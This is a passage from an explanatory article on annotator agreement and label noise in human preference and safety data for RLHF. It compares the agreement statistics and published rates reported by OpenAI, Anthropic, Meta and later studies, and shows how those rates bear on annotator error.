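# Annotator Agreement and Label Noise in Human Preference and Safety Data

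## How preference and safety labels are collected and how agreement is measured

Annotator agreement is the extent to which different people who label the same item give it the same label. For language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, annotators are paid to compare or rate a model's outputs, and their labels record which of two responses is better or whether a response is harmful. Developers train on these labels, but annotators often disagree about them. Part of the disagreement is label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the annotator would give on careful reflection or from what a stated standard requires. Careful annotators also disagree because they want different things from an answer and have different views of what counts as harmful. A developer would like to remove the mistakes and has reason to keep the differences of opinion, but the two look the same in the data.

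Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that RLHF is needed because programmers who try to write a formula for success usually leave loopholes, and for many tasks cannot write one at all. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can recognise one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

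Language models now do much of this judging. Lambert reports that academic work finds model-generated preference data about as good as human data, while the leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. As of 2026, no open-model developer has released its full human preference data together with its collection methods, so outsiders know about agreement mainly from technical reports and research datasets.

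### From one comparison to a training signal

In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or, in some safety work, the more harmful one. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One response bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the worry normal and suggests a single run-through and some rest.

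The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a numerical score for a response instead of predicting the next word. The assistant then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this method was used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The training also included a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the scores only approximate human judgment and become unreliable under heavy optimisation.

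The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The chance that an annotator picks A depends only on how much higher A's score is than B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, so a score only has meaning relative to other scores.

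To find the scores, the developer minimises a loss summed over all the recorded comparisons. For each one the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it grows as the probability falls. It is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores two points lower. Minimising the sum of these losses means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

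Each label pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, with a force proportional to the probability the reward model had given to the opposite choice. If the model already gives the better response a probability of 88%, a correct label pushes with a force of 0.12 and a mistaken one with 0.88, about seven times as hard. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A and 27 choose B, the loss for that pair alone is lowest when A's score leads by ln(73/27), or about one point. Training pushes the model toward that lead whether the 27 annotators chose B by mistake or preferred it.

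Kaufmann and colleagues point out that keeping the reward model separate from the assistant lets developers use ordinary supervised learning, test the reward model by itself, and score behaviour that no person has labelled. The InstructGPT team trained its reward model on about 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model's scores on the unlabelled prompts reflected whatever it had learned from its annotators, including their mistakes.

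Collection procedures vary in ways that affect label noise. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Errors in these comparisons are correlated, because an annotator who ranks one response three places too low reverses three comparisons. For Meta's Llama 2 family of models, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different variants of the model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). They also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

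Training discards much of the information about preference strength. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce every judgment to "chosen" and "rejected", so the loss treats strong and weak preferences alike. Meta did use preference strength for Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap in scores for more distinct pairs, but dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

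### Comparisons, ratings and safe/unsafe labels

A preference comparison is relative, so the chosen response may still be wrong or dangerous if the alternative was worse. In the Llama 2 safety data, for example, annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and one was safe and the other unsafe in the remaining 18%. Touvron and colleagues excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that safer responses are better. This policy is defensible for training a safe assistant, but it removes the cases in which an annotator's preference conflicted with the safety standard.

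A harm rating places a single item on a scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), for example, analyses harm ratings on a 100-point scale. Ratings record degree, but they also introduce a new source of mismatch because annotators can use the scale differently. Two annotators may order twenty prompts identically while one keeps to the middle of the scale and the other uses all of it. Exact matches are therefore a poor test of agreement on ratings, and a sensible measure has to treat 70 and 75 as closer than 5 and 95.

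A binary safe/unsafe label requires annotators to apply a cut-off, so they can disagree on the label when their impressions of a response are almost the same, and agree when their impressions differ greatly. Binary safety labels are also often imbalanced because most ordinary conversations are harmless, and this imbalance strongly affects agreement statistics.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the raw agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance, which depends on how often annotators use each label. Two annotators who choose between A and B by coin toss would agree on about half the items, while two who each flag one conversation in ten at random would agree on about 82%, mostly on conversations that neither flagged.

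Chance-corrected agreement is meant to allow for this. Most of the statistics take the form

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

where A_o is the observed agreement and A_e the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0. The statistics differ in A_e, and Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that nobody observes this quantity: it follows from an assumption about how people would label if they had nothing in common.

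Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators and calculates chance agreement from each one's label frequencies. If both flag 10% of items, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 for joint flags plus 0.9 × 0.9 for joint passes, or 0.82. Fleiss's kappa pools the frequencies across annotators, which extends it to more than two labels per item. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows any number of annotators and missing labels, and it suits ratings because the analyst can choose how to measure the distance between two labels. When there are two possible labels, Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of one label. This value is highest when the labels split evenly and falls as one becomes more common, whereas chance agreement in kappa rises. A related statistic, AC2, covers ordered scales.

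Suppose two annotators read the same 100 conversations and each flags 10 as unsafe, 3 of them flagged by both. They agree on those 3 and on the 83 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 86%. Chance agreement is 82% under Cohen's kappa, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. Chance agreement is 18% under AC1, so AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18) / 0.82, or about 0.83. If two annotators instead choose between responses A and B, each picking A half the time, and agree on 73 of 100 pairs, chance agreement is at or very near 50% under every method, and they all give about 0.46.

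| Statistic | Basis of the chance term | Flagging, 86% raw | A/B choice, 73% raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label frequencies | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Frequencies pooled over annotators | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled frequencies, small-sample adjustment | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.83 | 0.46 |

So the pair with the higher raw agreement has much lower corrected agreement by kappa, but much higher by AC1. Both values are calculated correctly. Kappa is low because when one annotator flags a conversation, the other flags it only three times in ten. AC1 mostly reflects the 83 conversations that neither annotator flagged.

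Researchers disagree about whether to prefer kappa or AC1. Kappa can be very low even when annotators almost always agree, a known paradox that AC1 avoids. But Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be well above zero for people who label independently. In the flagging example, two annotators who each flagged a random tenth of the conversations would have an expected AC1 of about 0.78, close to the 0.83 of the pair who shared three flags. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and publishing it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative statistic.

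The paradox occurs in practice, for example in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences. Two annotators checked 400 situations for whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same situation. Raw agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. In the same exercise, raw agreement on whether a preference applied to the situation was 99.25%, and kappa was 0.985. The −0.010 is more than an artefact, because the purpose of the check was to find items to reject and the annotators agreed on none. The same reasoning applies to safety labels, where the developer cares most about the rare harmful item.

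*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives the usual verbal scale for kappa, which Landis and Koch published in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. On that scale, agreement in the A/B example is moderate. An AC1 of 0.83 would count as almost perfect even though the two people share three flags out of ten, so the scale's terms for kappa should not be applied to AC1.

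The choice of statistic matters much less for balanced comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 comparisons. Raw pairwise agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss's kappa was 0.428, as expected when chance agreement is 50%. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. A reader who saw these three figures in separate papers might think they came from datasets of different quality.

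### What else moves the number

Measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are treated. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. On the opening question of each conversation, they agreed with one another 63% of the time when a tie counted as an answer and 81% of the time when ties were excluded. Part of that rise is due to chance, since random guesses would agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. Agreement corrected for chance still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62, because excluding ties discards the closest calls, reducing the votes counted from 721 to 479. The rating scale also affects whether annotators can report a tie. Lambert contrasts five-point preference scales, which have a midpoint for "no difference", with the eight-point scale in Anthropic's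 early work, which has no midpoint and so forces annotators with no preference to choose a side.

Agreement also depends on how similar the responses are. In the same MT-Bench study, agreement between GPT-4 and human judges rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Touvron and colleagues found the same pattern among human annotators, whose AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were nearly equal in quality. A team can therefore raise its agreement rate with the same annotators by having them compare a strong model with a weak one. As a developer's models improve and their responses converge, agreement may fall even though the annotators are as careful as before.

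Some teams drop weak preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" cases. Both percentages are rough because there were only 75 repeated comparisons in total, but dropping the weaker preferences is a reasonable way to get clean test data. Any agreement rate from such a subset applies only to the easier comparisons.

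The agreement rate also depends on who is compared with whom. Agreement between two annotators measures how interchangeable they are. Agreement between an annotator and a researcher measures how well the annotator has learned the developer's idea of a good answer, so a low figure may point to poor instructions. Agreement with a majority is almost bound to be higher than agreement between two annotators, at least when the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. In the research-report comparisons, an expert sides with the majority of three on every unanimous item and two times in three on the rest, which comes to about 86%. The same labels gave 71% agreement between pairs of experts. Even equal figures can be hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues compare the 73% agreement among their annotators with 73% among researchers on an earlier summarisation task, where both the people and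 the task were different.

### Where disagreement can come from

Two annotators might disagree over the replies to the panicking speaker for several reasons, and a record that one chose the blunt reply and the other chose the warm one is consistent with all of them.

When annotators disagree, one of them may have made a careless mistake, which they would usually correct on a second look. Menzner and Leidner count lapses of concentration among the ordinary causes of low agreement.

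An annotator may also have had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a "non-attitude", a term from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often answered almost at random. A second look does not help here because there is no considered judgment to recover. A preference that a person constructs on the spot from whatever seems salient falls between a non-attitude and a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that someone who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a real, if weak, preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They would not extend this to choices that vary with the order of presentation or the wording of the question.

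Annotators may disagree because the question is unclear. If they are asked to pick the more helpful reply, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may answer carefully and give the same answer every time, so asking the same annotator again will not expose the problem. Better instructions might remove it, and so might asking annotators how they interpreted the word.

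The remaining disagreement is between people who understood the same question and answered it carefully and consistently. This is value conflict in the broad sense, which includes both tastes and values. Ghafouri and colleagues group the two as genuine preferences, but a developer has different options for handling each. If some people like a brisk answer and others a gentle one, an assistant can give each user the style they like. If people disagree over whether an assistant should explain how to pick a lock, or joke about a religion, the answer affects others besides the user, so letting each user decide already takes a side.

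## The agreement rates published for InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

In their early reports on language-model assistants, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published summary agreement figures that do not separate causes of disagreement, such as lapses of attention and differences in values. Agreement was 73% for InstructGPT and 63% for Anthropic's first assistant, while Llama 2 had a Gwet's AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55. The three companies had different people judge different material, and they also had different views of the annotators' role.

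### Annotators trained to match the researchers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained language models on the choices of annotators from the labelling company Scale, and answered some of the same questions themselves. They agreed with the annotators 38% of the time on questions about sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries. The questions almost certainly offered more than two options, because both rates are below 50%, so neither is comparable with later rates for two-way choices. The researchers thought much of the disagreement was unavoidable, even among people who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent, because many of the outputs were so similar. But the annotators also rated the final models' summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor.

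Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close that gap. Their models summarised Reddit posts, and they defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good. They hired annotators only because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. New annotators labelled a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators also had to write down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss.

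On summaries from a single model, annotators agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. In the training data, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. When comparing annotators with researchers, the team excluded comparisons where either person had expressed indifference, so random choices would have agreed 50% of the time.

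These numbers are only weak evidence that the annotators matched the researchers better than the researchers matched one another. The four-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 4.5 points. Stiennon and colleagues use error bars of one standard error, so the 95% ranges are roughly twice as wide, at ±4 and ±8 points.

Within the project, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, and the easiest were between a model's summary and one written by a person. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Their agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. They could therefore usually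 settle a disagreement by talking, although some of them may simply have given way, and judgments made after a discussion are no longer independent.

Most comparisons in the dataset had only one label because the team wanted to collect as many comparisons as possible. Annotators drew 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, which made it possible to measure agreement. Where enough people had labelled the same comparison, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. So at least some of the disagreement was specific to individual annotators and cancelled out when the team combined their votes.

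For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the detailed instructions and the shared chat room but gave annotators much more varied work. The prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API and included stories, brainstorming, factual questions and advice. Some touched on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI chose its team of about 40 contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

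The contractors who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the test, to see whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model too. This second group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues use 95% confidence intervals, so the gap of nearly five points is too large to attribute to sampling error alone, unless the intervals are much too narrow.

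The five-point gap between the two groups does not show that the screening did harm. OpenAI selected people for their sensitivity to harmful content and their agreement with researchers, and neither guarantees that they will agree with one another on ordinary requests. The two groups may also have done different work. The unscreened group produced no training data, so its labels presumably came from the final evaluations. Annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness first in those evaluations, but put helpfulness to the user first during training. Some of the evaluations also compared very unequal models. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, whereas most training comparisons used responses from similarly trained models. Either difference could produce a five-point gap between equally careful groups, and OpenAI did not publish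 a comparison of the two groups on the same items.

Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates quite high and compare them with the 73 ± 4% from the summarisation study. As a 95% interval, that figure is about 73 ± 8%, which is compatible with nearly every two-way rate these teams published.

OpenAI also tested how much its annotators differed. It divided them into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and the choices of the group left out with 69.6 ± 0.9%. (A sentence in the appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) The drop of less than three points suggests that most of what a reward model learned from four groups also applied to the fifth.

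The paper confusingly uses "held-out" for both the group omitted in this test and the unscreened annotators. Everyone in the cross-validation had passed the same screening, so the small drop in accuracy shows that the reward model generalized to similar people, but it is much weaker evidence about the public. The model's accuracy of 72.4% is close to the agreement rate of 72.6%, but this doesn't show that the model had reached its accuracy ceiling, because that ceiling need not equal the agreement rate.

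### Annotators chosen for their writing

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took nearly the opposite view of the annotator's job and mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, without trying to define either word. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and saw two possible responses at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest response in the helpfulness task, and the more harmful one in red-teaming, where they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The conversation then continued from the chosen response.

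Anthropic recruited most of these people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It identified the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, read samples of their conversations, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It did not check how often the workers agreed with anyone when choosing them. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also judge its responses well, and reading conversations was simpler than checking labels. They also hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset as good value for money as a smaller one checked more closely.

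Judging annotators by their writing rather than by their agreement with the research team has some merit. A team that keeps only the annotators who agree with it will get higher agreement, but part of the increase comes from removing people with other opinions. If the team has no settled definition of helpfulness, it has little reason to treat its own choices as the standard. The drawback is that nobody checks the labels themselves, and good writing is only indirect evidence of good judgment.

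Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference. These comparisons would otherwise have counted as much as those with strong preferences, because Anthropic followed the common practice of weighting all comparisons equally.

Anthropic's researchers measured agreement only afterwards, by labelling about 320 comparisons from the test data themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. This rate is between researchers and crowdworkers, so it does not measure how often two crowdworkers would have agreed. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because their preference model (their term for a reward model) was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

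The sample came from a collection of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. If the researchers sampled the two types in proportion to their numbers, about 100 of the 320 judgments were about which response was more harmful. The single rate of 63% therefore doesn't show whether people agreed more about helpfulness or harmfulness.

Bai and colleagues call Anthropic's rate poor compared with those of the summarisation study and InstructGPT. But InstructGPT's 72.6% is agreement between annotators, whereas Anthropic's rate is agreement between workers and researchers. The closest counterpart is the summarisation study's rate of agreement between annotators and researchers, which was 77% on one model's summaries and an estimated 73% across the training data. Anthropic's rate is 10 to 14 points lower, and some of that gap must be because OpenAI had trained its annotators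 to choose as its researchers did, while Anthropic had asked its workers to follow their own intuitions.

The crowdworker in each conversation had written the request and knew what they hoped to get, whereas a researcher reading it later had to guess. But the researcher may sometimes have judged better. Anthropic told its workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A researcher who tried such a link would have good reason to disagree. The disagreements behind the 63% agreement rate therefore probably include both ordinary mistakes and cases in which the crowdworker was the better judge of the request.

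Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. A worker's occasional slips follow no pattern that a model could learn, so training on thousands of choices tends to recover what the workers usually preferred. The majority vote in the summarisation study had a similar effect. Neither method would remove a fault that most workers share, such as a liking for plausible links. The model's slight advantage over the crowdworkers could also easily be due to chance, since it was measured on only 320 comparisons.

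A separate set of comparisons, which Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, gives better evidence that the labels contained useful information. The preference model scored the intended answer higher in 86% of these comparisons, while another team had reported a mean human score of 75%. The model's three most confident errors were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a thorough but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. One would expect this mistake from a model whose annotators seldom checked facts.

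### Agreement and strength of preference in Llama 2

Meta collected far more data, over 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches and under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It gave no percentage agreement, reporting only that annotators agreed more often when one response was clearly better than the other. The closest measure it published is the accuracy of its two reward models, broken down by how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response.

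| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model on safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

On pairs where annotators were unsure, the reward models did little better than chance. Either those labels were close to random or the differences were too subtle for the models to learn, and the accuracies alone don't show which. Meta attributed the difficulty of close pairs to the subjectivity of annotators and their reliance on fine details.

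The safety model's overall accuracy was only 64.5%, compared with 94.3% on clear cases, because clear cases were a minority. At least 56% of the safety comparisons must have been marked "slightly better" or weaker. If more than 44% had been marked "better" or "significantly better", the overall accuracy would have been higher than 64.5%, even with all the rest in the "unsure" group.

These accuracies measure how often a model predicted an annotator's choice, not how often two annotators agreed. The 94.3% covers only choices that the annotator had marked as clear, and a second annotator might not have found the same cases clear. Meta's 63.2% for helpfulness is close to Anthropic's 63% only by coincidence.

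Meta tested its helpfulness reward model on several companies' data. The model was 63.2% accurate on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, 72.0% on Anthropic's, and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. These accuracies don't rank the companies' annotators, because Anthropic had already dropped its weakest preferences, while Meta kept comparisons marked "unsure". The summaries were also a narrower task, and Meta had included the other companies' comparisons in its training mixture. Still, the result shows how little can be concluded from the published agreement figures. Anthropic had called its agreement poor, yet Meta's model predicted Anthropic's comparisons more accurately than Meta's own.

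The AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 comes from a separate evaluation of the finished Llama 2 models. Meta had three annotators compare the models' responses with those of rival models on a seven-point scale, over about 4,000 prompts. It chose Gwet's AC2 because it found this statistic the most stable across different situations. Agreement was at the low end of the range when the models were evenly matched, as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT were. Llama 2 won 36% of those comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. AC2 gives partial credit for ratings that are close together, so nobody can convert it into a percentage without the individual ratings. Because these ratings evaluated finished models, they are at most indirect evidence about the comparisons on which Meta trained its reward models.

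### Why "60 to 77 percent" is not one scale

Excluding the AC2, the published agreement rates range from 60% for Anthropic's annotators to 77% for OpenAI's, but they don't all measure the same thing. The table shows what each figure measures. Its last row adds more recent expert comparisons, which Tencent and two Chinese universities first published in February 2026.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | On what | Ties | Agreement |
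|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Annotators with researchers | Summaries from one model | Left out if either person was indifferent | 77 ± 2% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | Summaries from one model | Left out if either person was indifferent | 73 ± 4% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Annotators with one another | Training comparisons | Not specified for this rate | 72% |
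| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened annotators with one another | Responses to varied prompts | Allowed in rankings; treatment in the rate not specified | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened annotators with one another | Responses to varied prompts | Allowed in rankings; treatment in the rate not specified | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 conversation turns | Crowdworkers' weakest preferences already removed | About 63% |
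| Llama 2, 2023 | Three annotators with one another | Llama 2 against rival models | Possible on a seven-point scale | AC2 of 0.37–0.55 |
| Research reports, 2026 | Three experts with one another | Two good reports on the same question | Not allowed | 71.4%; Fleiss's kappa 0.428 |

The summarisation study provides the most direct argument against comparing these rates on a single scale. Its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They were the same kind of people, doing the same task under the same definition of quality, so the 15-point difference came from the choice of comparisons alone. Anthropic's 63% is 14 points below the highest rate in the table, 77%, and differences in difficulty could account for that whole gap even if every team's annotators were equally careful.

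Who is being compared matters just as much. Annotators can agree often because they all misunderstand a task in the same way, or disagree often even though each of them knows what they want. A developer who wants annotators to apply a written policy should therefore care most about how often they agree with researchers, while a developer who wants to know whether users will like an assistant learns more from how often annotators agree with one another.

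How ties are counted also affects the percentages, as it did in the MT-Bench study. When a report omits this, as with InstructGPT, the level of agreement expected by chance is unknown. If that level was 50% for every project, correcting for it would turn 63% into 0.26 and 77% into 0.54. The second figure is about twice the first, so the uncorrected percentages may make the projects look more alike than they were.

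Agreement among the experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* was 71.4%, almost the same as among OpenAI's contractors, but the researchers made the experts' comparisons hard on purpose. They generated several long research reports for each question, removed those with evident errors or poor reasoning, and kept the best two, because they thought an obviously weak report would teach a model little about fine differences in quality. No one has given both groups the same items, so the similar rates don't show that expertise and careful checking make no difference.

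Agreement also varied by subject, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.503 for questions of law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement was 50%, these correspond to raw rates of about 75% and 67%. A developer with more legal questions in its data would have published a higher figure for the same sixteen experts.

### How much developers and researchers disclose

The 2026 project also documents its procedure much more fully than the earlier papers did. All sixteen experts held at least a master's degree. Before starting, each labelled 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' agreed answers on at least 80% of them. The guidelines required them to read both reports in full and write a short reason for each choice, and encouraged them to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on a pair. The software put the reports in random order and hid which model had written them. If the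 criteria conflicted, experts gave priority to whether a report answered the question, then to its usefulness, completeness and coherence.

The researchers reviewed any batch in which Fleiss's kappa fell below 0.4 and sent the pairs they rejected to other experts for labeling. This is sensible quality control, but it could make the final agreement rate somewhat higher than agreement on the first attempt. The practice round may have had a similar effect. The researchers wanted it to give the experts a common reading of the criteria without imposing a single taste, but an 80% threshold could exclude candidates who read the criteria correctly and weighed them differently, as well as those who misread them.

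Academic papers often omit agreement figures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language-processing conferences and in a related journal. The researchers used a language model to extract the details, after checking it against papers they had labelled themselves. The papers usually state how annotators were recruited (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they labelled (86.0%), but much less often mention annotator training (18.7%) or make the guidelines available (34.1%). The study lists agreement values among the details that remain substantially underreported.

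The omissions were worse when researchers used people to evaluate a model's output than when they used them to build a dataset. This is a problem for comparing assistants, because claims that people prefer one model to another rest on such evaluations. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, but more slowly after the conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Actual reporting may be somewhat worse than these percentages suggest, because the audit found its papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", and authors who mention their annotators there may also describe them more fully. The audit did not cover companies' technical reports, so it gives no rate for the developers of commercial assistants.

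Kunilovskaya and colleagues also measured agreement among their own annotators, who were professors, researchers and students reading papers in their own field. They gave identical answers 79.2% of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585. They agreed well on facts that papers state outright, such as payment, and less well on what they had to infer, such as how expert a paper's annotators were or whether its guidelines were complete enough to reuse.

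## What an agreement rate implies about annotator error

When annotators agree 73% of the time, the share of wrong labels depends on why they disagree and is not necessarily 27%. The simplest assumption is that every comparison has one correct answer and that annotators miss it independently, so one person's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

Suppose one annotator picks the correct response with probability p and another with probability q. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding these and rearranging gives the agreement rate:

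A = ½[1 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)].

The term 2p − 1 is an annotator's advantage over guessing. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who never errs. Agreement depends on the product of two such advantages, so it falls faster than accuracy does: two annotators who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons, and two who are right 80% of the time agree on 68%. If both are equally accurate,

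p = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)].

The 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues found among their screened contractors then implies an accuracy of about 84%, and the 77.3% among the unscreened group implies about 87%. The screened contractors' flip rate ε would be about 16%, well below their 27.4% disagreement rate, because two contractors disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. In 100 comparisons, both would be right on about 70 and both wrong on about 3, and they would disagree on the other 27.

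Agreement alone cannot show that annotators are usually right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two people who always gave the wrong answer to a two-way question would agree perfectly. In a more realistic case, annotators may share some of their mistakes. In one project to label names in text, for example, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names. When mistakes are shared, an estimate of accuracy that assumes annotators err independently will be too high.

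Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, turn this into an upper limit on accuracy that holds for any number of answer options. The average accuracy of a large group of annotators is at most about √A, or 85% for the screened contractors, as long as one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. With only two options, the limit is the 84% calculated above.

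The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is harder to convert into error rates, because the two groups may differ in accuracy. If the researchers never erred, the workers were right 63% of the time. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the workers were right about 69% of the time, and if both groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75.5% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so it is also possible that the workers never erred and the researchers were right only 63% of the time. With a five-point margin of sampling error on the 63%, the equal-accuracy estimate ranges from 70% to 80%.

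### Three explanations of the same rate

A contractor would reach 84% accuracy by recognising the better response in 67% of comparisons and guessing in the other 33%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, where an annotator has some probability of judging each comparison carefully and otherwise guesses at random. If errors are independent, each contractor guesses on a different third of the comparisons.

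But the contractors might all be guessing on the same comparisons. If about 55% of the pairs are so close that everyone guesses at random, and everyone agrees on the rest, two contractors will again agree 72.6% of the time (45.2% plus half of 54.8%). Nobody is then making mistakes in any useful sense, because neither response in the close pairs is better.

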